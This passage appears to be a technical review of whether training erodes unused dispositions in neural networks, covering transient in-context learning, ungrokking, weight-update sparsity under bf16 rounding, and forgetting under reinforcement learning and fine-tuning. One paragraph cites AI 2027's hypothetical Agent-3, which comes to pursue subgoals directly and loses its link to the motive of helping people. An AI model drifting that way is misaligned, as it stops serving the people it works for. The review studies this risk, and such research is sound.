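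Singh and colleagues suggest that memorizing replaces in-context learning because copying labels from the context is slightly imprecise. Attention always gives a little weight to pictures that don't match, which limits how confident the network can be in a copied label. Training keeps rewarding extra confidence in right answers, so memorizing has a small but lasting advantage. The network was therefore still using in-context learning in this training, even though memorizing made it redundant.

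### Two strategies that share a part

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer network small enough to analyze in detail. Each sequence had only two labelled pictures before the final picture. The network eventually ended up using a hybrid strategy. It used memorized knowledge to decide which of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the final picture, then copied that label, even if it stood next to the wrong picture.

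The two strategies coexisted from about 94,000 to 625,000 training steps, and the hybrid dominated after that. Both used the second layer to find a label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, attention heads linked each label to the picture before it for in-context learning, while the same heads attended to the label itself for the hybrid.

Swapping layers between checkpoints confirmed this. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, its behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start of training. When they combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later checkpoints, the network behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint.

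The shared second layer also helped in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when it started with the second layer of a network that had already settled on the hybrid. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and describe it with a simple model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + κ · |a|² · |d|²

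E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid. Only in-context learning uses the numbers in a, and only the hybrid uses those in d. Both errors also depend on shared numbers. μ is the hybrid's lasting advantage, and κ is the strength of the competition.

With μ = 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of at least 0.1 · E₂, so training keeps improving the hybrid. Once the hybrid is perfect, E₂ is zero and so is the first term, whatever the value of a. Only the competition term still acts on a, and it shrinks a towards zero. If κ were zero, a would stay where it was. In this model, the ability disappears because it competes with its replacement, and redundancy alone would not erase it.

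The evidence indicates that the ability faded because strategies competed, although they competed for attention heads rather than for directions in a layer. Weight decay can't be the cause, because the ability faded without it. Random drift is also unlikely, since different starting weights changed when the ability faded but not whether it did.

### What made in-context learning last

In-context learning persisted in the two-layer network when the sequence contained an exact copy of the picture to be labelled, instead of another drawing of the same character. Using exact copies made copying more precise and removed the hybrid's advantage. In 12-layer networks trained this way, the ability showed no sign of declining, though it had not completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer run either.

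In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a moderate penalty on large weights (weight decay) also kept in-context learning intact for the whole run, and the memorized labels faded instead. Weight decay had this effect when applied to the feed-forward layers, but not when applied to the attention layers alone. Transformers seem to store much of what they memorize in the feed-forward layers, so the penalty preserved in-context learning by limiting memorization.

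More varied data slowed the loss. When the total number of pictures was fixed at 256,000, in-context learning lasted longer with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each than with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each. It also lasted longer when a few characters were common and most were rare, like words in human language, but it never appeared when the imbalance was extreme.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derive a formula for when a network switches from a general strategy to a memorized one:

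N* = (K / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1 − α))

N* is the number of training steps until the switch, K measures how much more complex the memorized strategy is, and ΔL is how much it lowers the training loss. The constants γ and α come from fitting the formula to trained networks. If α is 0.5, halving ΔL makes the switch take four times as long. The time approaches infinity as ΔL approaches zero, so a general strategy that is almost as good as the memorized one could last through any realistic amount of training.

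Network size has mixed effects. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly when the network's main activations had more dimensions, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward layers made memorization more likely. Apparently, the extra room a larger network has for memorized answers can outweigh the benefit of less crowding.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that the general strategy is an early, simplified version of the memorized one that happens to work on new tasks too. If so, in-context learning fades in these experiments because the network finishes memorizing its training tasks. The effect would then be a poor model for how concern for people might fade, since that concern is not a simplified version of programming skill.

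### Ungrokking: from a general rule back to memorized answers

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found that a network can first memorize its training examples and only much later learn the rule behind them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can also lose the rule and go back to memorizing, which the paper calls *ungrokking*.

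Their main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A one-layer transformer trained on all 12,769 possible pairs learned a general method that represents numbers as rotations and combines the angles. The researchers then continued training on a small subset of these pairs. The network already answered all of them correctly, and they were consistent with the general method. Yet when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%.

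Varma and colleagues explain this by *circuit efficiency*, the strength of output that a circuit produces for a given size of its weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example, but a general circuit does not. Suppose the weight penalty is 100 for the general circuit and 0.1 per example for the memorizing circuit. The penalty for memorizing is then 200 with 2,000 examples and 50 with 500. The two circuits have equal penalties at 1,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*. Below that size, weight decay favours memorizing, and training gradually shifts weight from the general circuit to the memorizing one.

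The experiments showed such a threshold, but it depended on whether the network had already learned the general method. Networks that had learned it kept an accuracy of about 70% when trained on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy.

In one typical run, the network had learned the general method by step 6,000. Ungrokking appeared on other arithmetic tasks in runs of 100,000 further steps. The general method was redundant, as in-context learning had been, but here it was lost because weight decay favored a competing method that needed smaller weights.

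### The same loss with and without weight decay

The theory predicts that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the final accuracy after ungrokking, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Varma and colleagues confirmed this for addition, where the results for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. The prediction assumes some weight decay, but they acknowledge that grokking can occur without any, so something else must also favour efficient circuits.

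Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, report that a network can lose a learned ability without weight decay or any change in the data. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. Its accuracy on new pictures peaked at about one million steps and later fell to about 50%, although the network still classified every training picture correctly. A weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the fall.

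This case comes closer to passive decay, because no new task replaced the ability. Prakash and Martin attribute the loss to overfitting, because the strongest pattern in the first layer came to resemble a particular digit instead of a general template. Random drift may also have contributed, since AdamW enlarges even small gradients.

Weight decay thus preserved in-context learning and digit recognition but helped remove the general method for addition. Circuit efficiency can explain at least why in-context learning survived and the addition method did not. Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning survived under decay because it was more efficient than memorizing, while in ungrokking the small dataset made memorizing more efficient. If a disposition has no rival, its efficiency does not matter in this way, and decay shrinks its unused weights at the usual rate.

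### Possible cases in larger language models

The evidence from larger models is indirect. *LLM360 K2* (2025) follows a model with 65 billion parameters through 120 checkpoints of pretraining. The model's score on 1,319 school mathematics problems rose almost steadily, but it lost the ability to solve a few of them. It correctly answered one problem, about eating two fifths of 60 oranges, at all of 20 checkpoints midway through training but at only one of the last 20.

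K2's developers call these findings preliminary. They picked out seven problems because the model got worse at them, and a few such declines could arise by chance among 1,319 problems. One decline may reflect better knowledge, because the model began to assume that someone who "worked for an entire week" had worked five days rather than seven.

Studies of features during pretraining also show apparent losses. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that early features of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B mostly detected word endings and irregular plurals, while later ones detected more abstract patterns. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 24.1% of the features in the same model's output layer peaked early and then decayed. But the share fell to 0.02% when the tool was refitted without the checkpoints before step 256. Much of the apparent loss therefore depends on which checkpoints are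 used to fit the tool.

### How reinforcement learning on a pretrained model differs

The small networks' weights could move much farther during training than a pretrained model's weights can during reinforcement learning. Ignoring weight decay, the sum of the learning rates over all updates roughly limits how far Adam or AdamW can move a weight.

| Training | Learning rate | Weight decay | Updates | Sum of learning rates |
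|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, 12 layers | 3 × 10⁻⁴, then falling | none | up to 50 million | up to 270 |
| In-context learning, 2 layers | 10⁻⁵ | none | about 625,000 | 6 |
| Ungrokking on other arithmetic tasks | 10⁻³ | around 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | none | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Typical reinforcement learning | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

These experiments all allowed at least about 600 times as much movement as a typical reinforcement learning run. A similar loss is therefore less likely in such a run, but still possible, because the experiments with random rewards changed a model's use of code through much smaller movements.

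Weight decay was also far stronger in the ungrokking experiments. At a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a decay coefficient of 1, an unused weight halves in about 700 updates, compared with millions in reinforcement learning. The networks were tiny, too. The two-layer one had to fit labels for 12,800 characters into activations of 64 numbers, so its strategies competed more than they would in a large model.

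The most important difference is that in the experiments on in-context learning and ungrokking, another strategy took over the job of the lost ability. Concern for people could be replaced this way during programming training only if it plays a part in writing the program. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 at first derives its subgoals from the motive of helping people and later pursues them directly. Both ways of working lead to the same behaviour in training, just as copying a label from the context and remembering it do. If they compete for the same circuits and direct pursuit is even slightly more reliable, long training could remove the link to the motive without penalizing the motive itself.

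Varied training might prevent this. If the right subgoal depends on what the people in each task want, a memorized subgoal will often be wrong, so the model will still need to work out what would help them.

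## What reinforcement learning changes in the weights of large models

The small networks lost abilities in training runs that let their weights change a lot. Researchers can measure this change directly in a large model when its developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The simplest measure is the share of weights that keep their original value. A high share suggests that unused dispositions are more likely to survive, since training can't directly damage weights it doesn't change.

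### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* compares published models trained with seven algorithms. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. The changes were spread fairly evenly across layers and weight matrices.

Weights seem to stay unchanged mainly because the model trains on text it already finds likely. After supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, 91% of its weights were unchanged, compared with only about 7% when models trained on pairs of better and worse answers that were unlike their own. A penalty on KL divergence made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged in a run with it and 68.8% in one without.

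These counts treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a weight could double from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and still be counted as unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value did not change at all. By this stricter test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives some of their results.

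| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 53.8% |
| The same model | Reinforcement learning on code | 45.5% |
| The same model | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
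| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 30B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 91.7% |

The two kinds of training still differ after the correction, but the long run changed more than 60% of the weights. To interpret such figures, we need to know how computers store weights.

### How a small update disappears

Large models usually run in bf16, a 16-bit number format. One bit stores the sign, eight store the power of two, and seven store the binary digits after the leading 1. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers.

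Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.000061 apart. The closest value to 0.01 is 0.010010, and the next one up is 0.010071. If an optimizer adds 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 0.010010, the result is 0.010011, which rounds back to 0.010010. The same happens to the next update, so even a million such updates would leave the weight unchanged. A single update has to exceed half the gap, about 0.00003, to change the weight.

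Many training systems avoid this loss by keeping an *fp32 master copy*, a second set of weights in a 32-bit format. The optimizer adds its updates to this copy, and the model runs on a version rounded to bf16. Neighbouring fp32 values near 0.01 are only about 10⁻⁹ apart, so small updates accumulate in the copy until they are large enough to change the bf16 value. If each update is 10⁻⁶ and all are in the same direction, this takes 31 updates, which move the copy by 0.000031. If the directions are random, it typically takes about 900.

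Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how many weights of a 30-billion-parameter model changed in an average training step, depending on the format:

| Format | Bits for the digits | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | 99.5% |
| fp16 | 10 | 2.4% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.6% |
| fp8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

Nearly every weight gets an update at every step, but nearly all of these updates are too small to register in bf16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) likewise found that about 99% of weights received a gradient at each step. In the five models it checked, the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, far too large for one update at a typical learning rate to change its bf16 value.

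Rounding can also cancel weight decay, even in fp32. The largest fp32 number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, the decay factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1. Subtracting 10⁻⁸ of the weight also fails, because an fp32 value changes only if the update is at least about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. Some optimizers add the decay to the gradient update before rounding, which preserves the decay on average for weights that receive gradients, but a weight without any gradient still doesn't change. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 1 − 10⁻⁷, which rounds to about 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the weights decay slightly faster than intended.

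### A measured case from robotics

Singh's October 2026 audit, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for training robot-control models that take in images and instructions and output movements. In nine, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in bf16 with no fp32 copy. Five of the nine trained only small adapters, at learning rates high enough for typical updates to survive, and the other four trained full weight matrices.

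Singh then trained two models on simulated tasks and checked every 100 steps how many weights an update had left unchanged. When all the trainable weights of the small model SmolVLA were stored in bf16, rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at least 96% at 10⁻⁵. With an fp32 copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed unchanged in a step. The table compares success rates with a full fp32 copy to success rates with the recipes from the open toolkit LeRobot, which store most trainable weights in bf16.

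| Model | Learning rate | Success with LeRobot's recipe | Success with an fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The gap at SmolVLA's default learning rate shrank to 4.2 points when the robot planned its movements more often. At the lower rates, the models were undertrained even with the copy, and a higher rate might make up for some of the lost updates. The training loss fell in every setting, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

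These runs used supervised training on demonstrations, but the arithmetic is the same for reinforcement learning, which usually uses even lower learning rates. A language model trained this way would preserve its unused dispositions well but learn its new task poorly, because small weight updates would be lost to rounding. Weight decay wouldn't weaken the dispositions either, since the decay factor also rounds to 1 in bf16.

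### What the share of unchanged weights measures

If rounding hides most changes, a finer format or larger updates should reveal them. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are in fp32, although the model performs no better. The share of unchanged weights therefore mainly reflects how far the weights moved relative to the gaps between adjacent bf16 values.

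Noise alone can change many of a model's stored weights. If a weight of 0.01 takes 3,000 random steps of 10⁻⁶, it typically moves by 0.000055, enough to change its stored value in 58% of cases. The long run in Zhu's table changed 62% of its weights, so many of those changes could be random drift unrelated to the task. But noise doesn't always have this much effect. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, though that figure comes from the older test, which uses a fixed limit.

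Experiments with a simpler optimizer also suggest that many of the changes are unnecessary. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, which doesn't scale up small gradients. Plain gradient descent changed between 0.02% and 0.46% of the weights, and the models did about as well. On six mathematics and science tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0% with it and 69.5% with AdamW, which changed about 9% of the weights. If this holds in longer runs, developers could avoid much of the change to weights that the task doesn't need.

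### Three gates and the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because different training runs tend to change the same weights. They propose that every update passes through three "gates".

The first gate limits how far a step can change the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would rarely give. If one step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the length of the weight change is at most about

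√(2K/μ)

Here μ is the sensitivity of the outputs to movement in the least sensitive direction that the update uses. The bound allows only small changes to weights that strongly affect the answers. But μ covers only outputs on the training tasks, and a direction that matters only when someone is grieving may have almost no effect on answers to sorting problems. If so, μ is close to zero for that direction, and the bound allows a large change. The first gate therefore gives the least protection to the weights that an unused disposition depends on.

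The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along v, multiplies it by the strength σ and outputs the result along u. The strongest parts define the *principal directions*. A small update can't change any strength by more than the update's size, and it can rotate the principal directions only slightly if their strengths are well separated from the weaker ones. These bounds hold for any small update, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning tends to update along the weaker directions. Rounding, the third gate, hides the smallest changes.

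Measurements of several models support the second gate. Reinforcement learning left the strengths almost the same and barely rotated the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one trained by each method, differed in the same way even though they had reached similar scores in mathematics. Models trained as agents, to search the web or fix software, showed the same small changes as those trained on mathematics.

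Zhu and colleagues also looked at *principal weights*, the individual entries that contribute most to the principal directions. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Rounding must explain part of this, because principal weights tend to be large and bf16 rounds away more of the change in large weights. The results of a training experiment are harder to explain by rounding. When the researchers trained only the principal half of the weights, learning was slower than in any other version. When they trained only weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, the run closely followed full training.

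### Do different runs change the same things?

Five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. Of the weights in one attention matrix that changed in at least one of two runs, 58% changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. To test whether the pretrained weights cause this overlap, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of two layers in another model without changing its outputs. The overlap with a run without the rotation fell to chance in those layers but stayed high elsewhere. The rotation also changed which individual weights were large or small, so rounding could explain the result as well as geometry could.

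Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal in every layer. A weight that rose in one run was about as likely to fall as to rise in the other. One run might therefore weaken a disposition that depends on those weights while another strengthens it.

### Training a random 1% of the weights

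In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of a model's weights and froze the rest. They repeated this with 20 different random selections, any two of which shared almost no weights. On mathematics problems, nearly all the resulting models did as well as or better than one with all its weights trained. Training even 0.05% of the weights often worked, but performance collapsed when the share fell below about 0.01%.

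Their explanation is that only a few directions of change matter for the task. In one model with 490 million weights, they estimated about 44. Each direction is spread over many weights, so a random selection of a few million weights can reproduce a change along any of these directions.

The selected weights had to move further. When only 1% of the weights were trained, the best learning rate was 100 times higher than when all of them were. This is expected with AdamW, which moves each weight by a similar amount per step, so a hundredth of the weights must move 100 times as far to have the same combined effect on the output. The total movement, measured as a straight-line distance, is about ten times greater than in full training, even though 99% of the weights haven't moved.

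So changing only a few weights can still have a large effect on a model's behavior. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which training 13 adapter parameters brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. A similarly small change could weaken a disposition in how a model responds to people, and a count of unchanged weights would not reveal it.

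### What this means for an unused disposition

Wholesale loss of unused dispositions still seems unlikely in runs of this length, given these measurements. A feature or readout that uses many weights across several layers would survive if each weight moved by a small fraction of its size in an unrelated direction, because such changes mostly cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning is a greater concern than reinforcement learning because it changes more weights and disturbs the principal directions more.

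It is less clear that avoiding the principal directions protects concern for people. Those directions carry the strongest signals in a layer, which probably include much of what the model needs for ordinary text. A response to grief is needed far less often and could depend on the weaker directions, where reinforcement learning makes most of its changes. Zhu and colleagues didn't test where dispositions lie, so their finding is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserves common abilities than that it preserves rare ones.

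Comparing weights also can't replace testing behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of weight changes consistently predicted forgetting, whereas KL divergence on the new task did.

### Longer runs

Most of the experiments were short. Adewuyi and colleagues trained for 100 to 150 steps, Zhu and colleagues mostly for 150 to 320, and Miahi and Belilovsky for 400. Even the public run of more than 3,000 steps is short compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Leading laboratories rarely publish step counts for their strongest models, and those counts may be much higher. The share of unchanged weights fell during training in several of these studies. It seemed to level off at about 80% in one run, but it fell far below that during the long run in Zhu's table.

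A longer run would move the weights much further if successive updates pointed in the same direction than if they were random. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. In supervised fine-tuning the two were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but in reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007. Most of the movement in reinforcement learning therefore looks more like a random walk than a steady push. However, this comparison would miss a weak but consistent push that would outweigh the noise in a long run.

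## Forgetting experiments in language models

Researchers also study forgetting behaviourally, by training a model on one task and testing it on others. Shenfeld and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons in *RL's Razor*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They found that reinforcement learning damages earlier abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning does.

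### Comparing the two kinds of training

Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Both methods used the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning also needed example answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Reinforcement learning used only a pass-or-fail reward, with no KL penalty and no weight decay. In a fourth test, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

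A run that learns more may also forget more, so comparing one run of each kind would be misleading. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had forgotten least at each level of accuracy on the new task. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, popular misconceptions, exam knowledge, instruction following, pronouns and programming.

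With reinforcement learning, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved on the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, it consistently fell, and in mathematics even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop. The two methods used overlapping learning rates, so smaller steps don't explain the difference. The result is more reassuring because the reinforcement learning rates were at least ten times the typical 10⁻⁶, but each run made only one pass through its data.

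The researchers also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. On a scale where 1 means that the representations keep the same relations to one another, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

### KL divergence as a predictor

Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, whichever method had produced the change. For one prompt, this divergence is

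KL = Σ p₀ · log(p₀ / p)

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to the same output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this one number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

To test the relationship over many more runs, the researchers built a toy version of the experiment. A three-layer network learned from 500 pictures of clothes and 500 handwritten digits, then trained only on telling odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the task had many correct solutions. Using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, the researchers compared how well different measures predicted the loss of accuracy on clothes.

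| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to trained model | 96% |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 93% |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 34% to 58% |
| Size of the change in activations, two measures | 52% to 55% |

They also worked out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So forgetting depends on which solution the network ends up with, and reinforcement learning reduces it only by tending to find a solution close to the original network.

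### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers 60% of the time. If it stops giving wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, it gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. This is the always-correct distribution closest to the original, with a KL divergence from the trained model to the original of −log 0.4, or 0.92. If a developer instead uses supervised fine-tuning on examples that all give answer B, the divergence moves towards −log 0.1, or 2.3.

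Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and reinforces the successful ones, so it tends towards solutions close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for an idealized family of distributions that doesn't generally include neural networks. An experiment on a chemistry task supports this explanation. Training on the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on both good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

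The nearest solution also preserves, at least on the training prompts, a habit that doesn't affect the reward, such as adding considerate remarks to code. Noise and clipping can still shift the habit.

The protection weakens as the task gets harder. If only 1% of the model's original answers are correct, even the nearest perfect solution has a divergence of 4.6, five times that of the example above. Long training on problems a model can barely solve could therefore change it much more than these short runs did.

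### Replay and spare capacity

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat forgetting as a change in the model's predictions on its earlier training text. They prevented most of it with *replay*, which mixes old material into the new training. A language model can generate this material itself, so the developer doesn't need the original data.

The simplest test trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks with digits, one after another. The model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it was also trained on examples it had generated before each new task. In a larger test, a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics. Penalizing changes in its predictions on earlier text greatly reduced forgetting, and generated text worked about as well as real text for this purpose. With low-rank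 adaptation, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Replay can't help much if the model has no room for the new material. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models mostly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model falls between the two, at about 840 tokens per parameter. This limit matters less for reinforcement learning, which adds little new information.

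In Marek's experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, though replay helped more than size did. Shenfeld and colleagues found no benefit from size when they fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The results may differ because Marek's larger models had reached the same loss with less text, which left them more spare capacity. Released models of different sizes may not differ in this way.

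Most of Marek's models had at most 46 million parameters. In the only billion-scale experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama assistant on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. It produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests.

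Such text would often include people in distress, so it should help preserve the features that represent them. It is less certain to preserve the assistant's caring replies, because predicting the next line of a story may not use the same readout as producing those replies.

### How penalties and replay exercise old behaviour

A KL penalty changes the objective of reinforcement learning to

average reward − β · KL

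where β sets the strength of the penalty. If considerate remarks become rarer during training on code, the KL term grows and the objective falls, even though the test results stay the same. The penalty therefore turns an unexercised habit into an exercised one, since losing it now has a cost. Replay does the same for behaviour that the new task never elicits, as long as the old material elicits it.

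*RL's Razor* shows that a penalty isn't always necessary, since its language models kept their old abilities without one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a simple model with one old and one new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. If old examples are mixed in, the old behaviour's share equals theirs, so 5% replay preserves a share of 5%. KL-regularized reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour without replay, and disturbs it very little if the two behaviours are clearly distinct. But this assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, and a developer would need to ensure that for an unexercised disposition.

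### What a KL measurement on the new task can miss

Both the penalty and the predictor in *RL's Razor* measure KL divergence on prompts from the new task. If that task were sorting problems, the measure would be zero for a model that answered them exactly as before, even if the model now responded quite differently to a bereaved user.

The measure is also insensitive to habits that appear only rarely on the new task. If a remark falls from 50% of answers to 5%, that change alone contributes 0.83 to the divergence. A fall from 1% to 0.1% is also tenfold but contributes only 0.014. A penalty strong enough to protect the common habit may do little to protect the rare one.

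Of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the one on popular misconceptions comes closest to testing a disposition, because it measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. None tests concern for people. The results are therefore good evidence about general abilities in short runs, but only indirect evidence about dispositions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same objection to KL penalties and derive a limit on how much performance on an old task can fall:

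fall in average reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the *old* task. With pass-or-fail rewards and answers of 1,000 tokens, even a divergence of 0.0001 per token allows the old task's pass rate to fall by up to 22 percentage points. The real fall may be far smaller, but a low divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee a small fall on the old one unless the two tasks are similar.

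In one set of experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text and images learned five tasks in turn by reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy fell from 59.3% right after learning each task to 48.5% at the end of training. With a KL penalty on the current task, it fell from 58.7% to 52.2%. The penalty therefore reduced forgetting somewhat at this size, but it gave no consistent benefit across the three model sizes tested.

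Studies testing whether KL divergence predicts forgetting also have conflicting results. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), scores for safety and helpfulness fell as models moved further from their starting point during fine-tuning on school mathematics. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught two models new facts from two datasets. On one dataset, larger divergence went with more forgetting, but on the other the relationship was often reversed. Each comparison had only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the rule, but it suggests the rule may not hold for every kind of training.

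### Large losses behind stable averages

The most serious evidence against the favourable picture comes from Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*. They trained models that read text and images for 600 steps of reinforcement learning on a single task (navigation, medical questions or visual puzzles). In the worst case, a 2-billion-parameter model learned to answer the medical questions almost perfectly, but its score for counting objects in pictures fell by 67%. Averages over ten benchmarks hardly changed, because scores in science and reasoning rose in the same runs.

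The trained model still wrote fluent explanations, but they no longer matched the picture. It described objects that weren't there, took shortcuts and stopped checking its answers. Some of this change could be active overwriting, if shortcuts were enough to earn the reward on medical questions. Weight decay can't be the cause, because this run didn't use any.

A KL penalty on the training prompts didn't reliably prevent such losses, and in one case the score on the worst-affected benchmark still fell by 36%. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens worked better. With 1,280 such sequences, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across three tasks and three model sizes. Random tokens have nothing to do with counting, so much of the damage must have come from general changes that affect many kinds of input. The researchers' theory predicts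 that random tokens can't protect an ability closely tied to what the new task changes.

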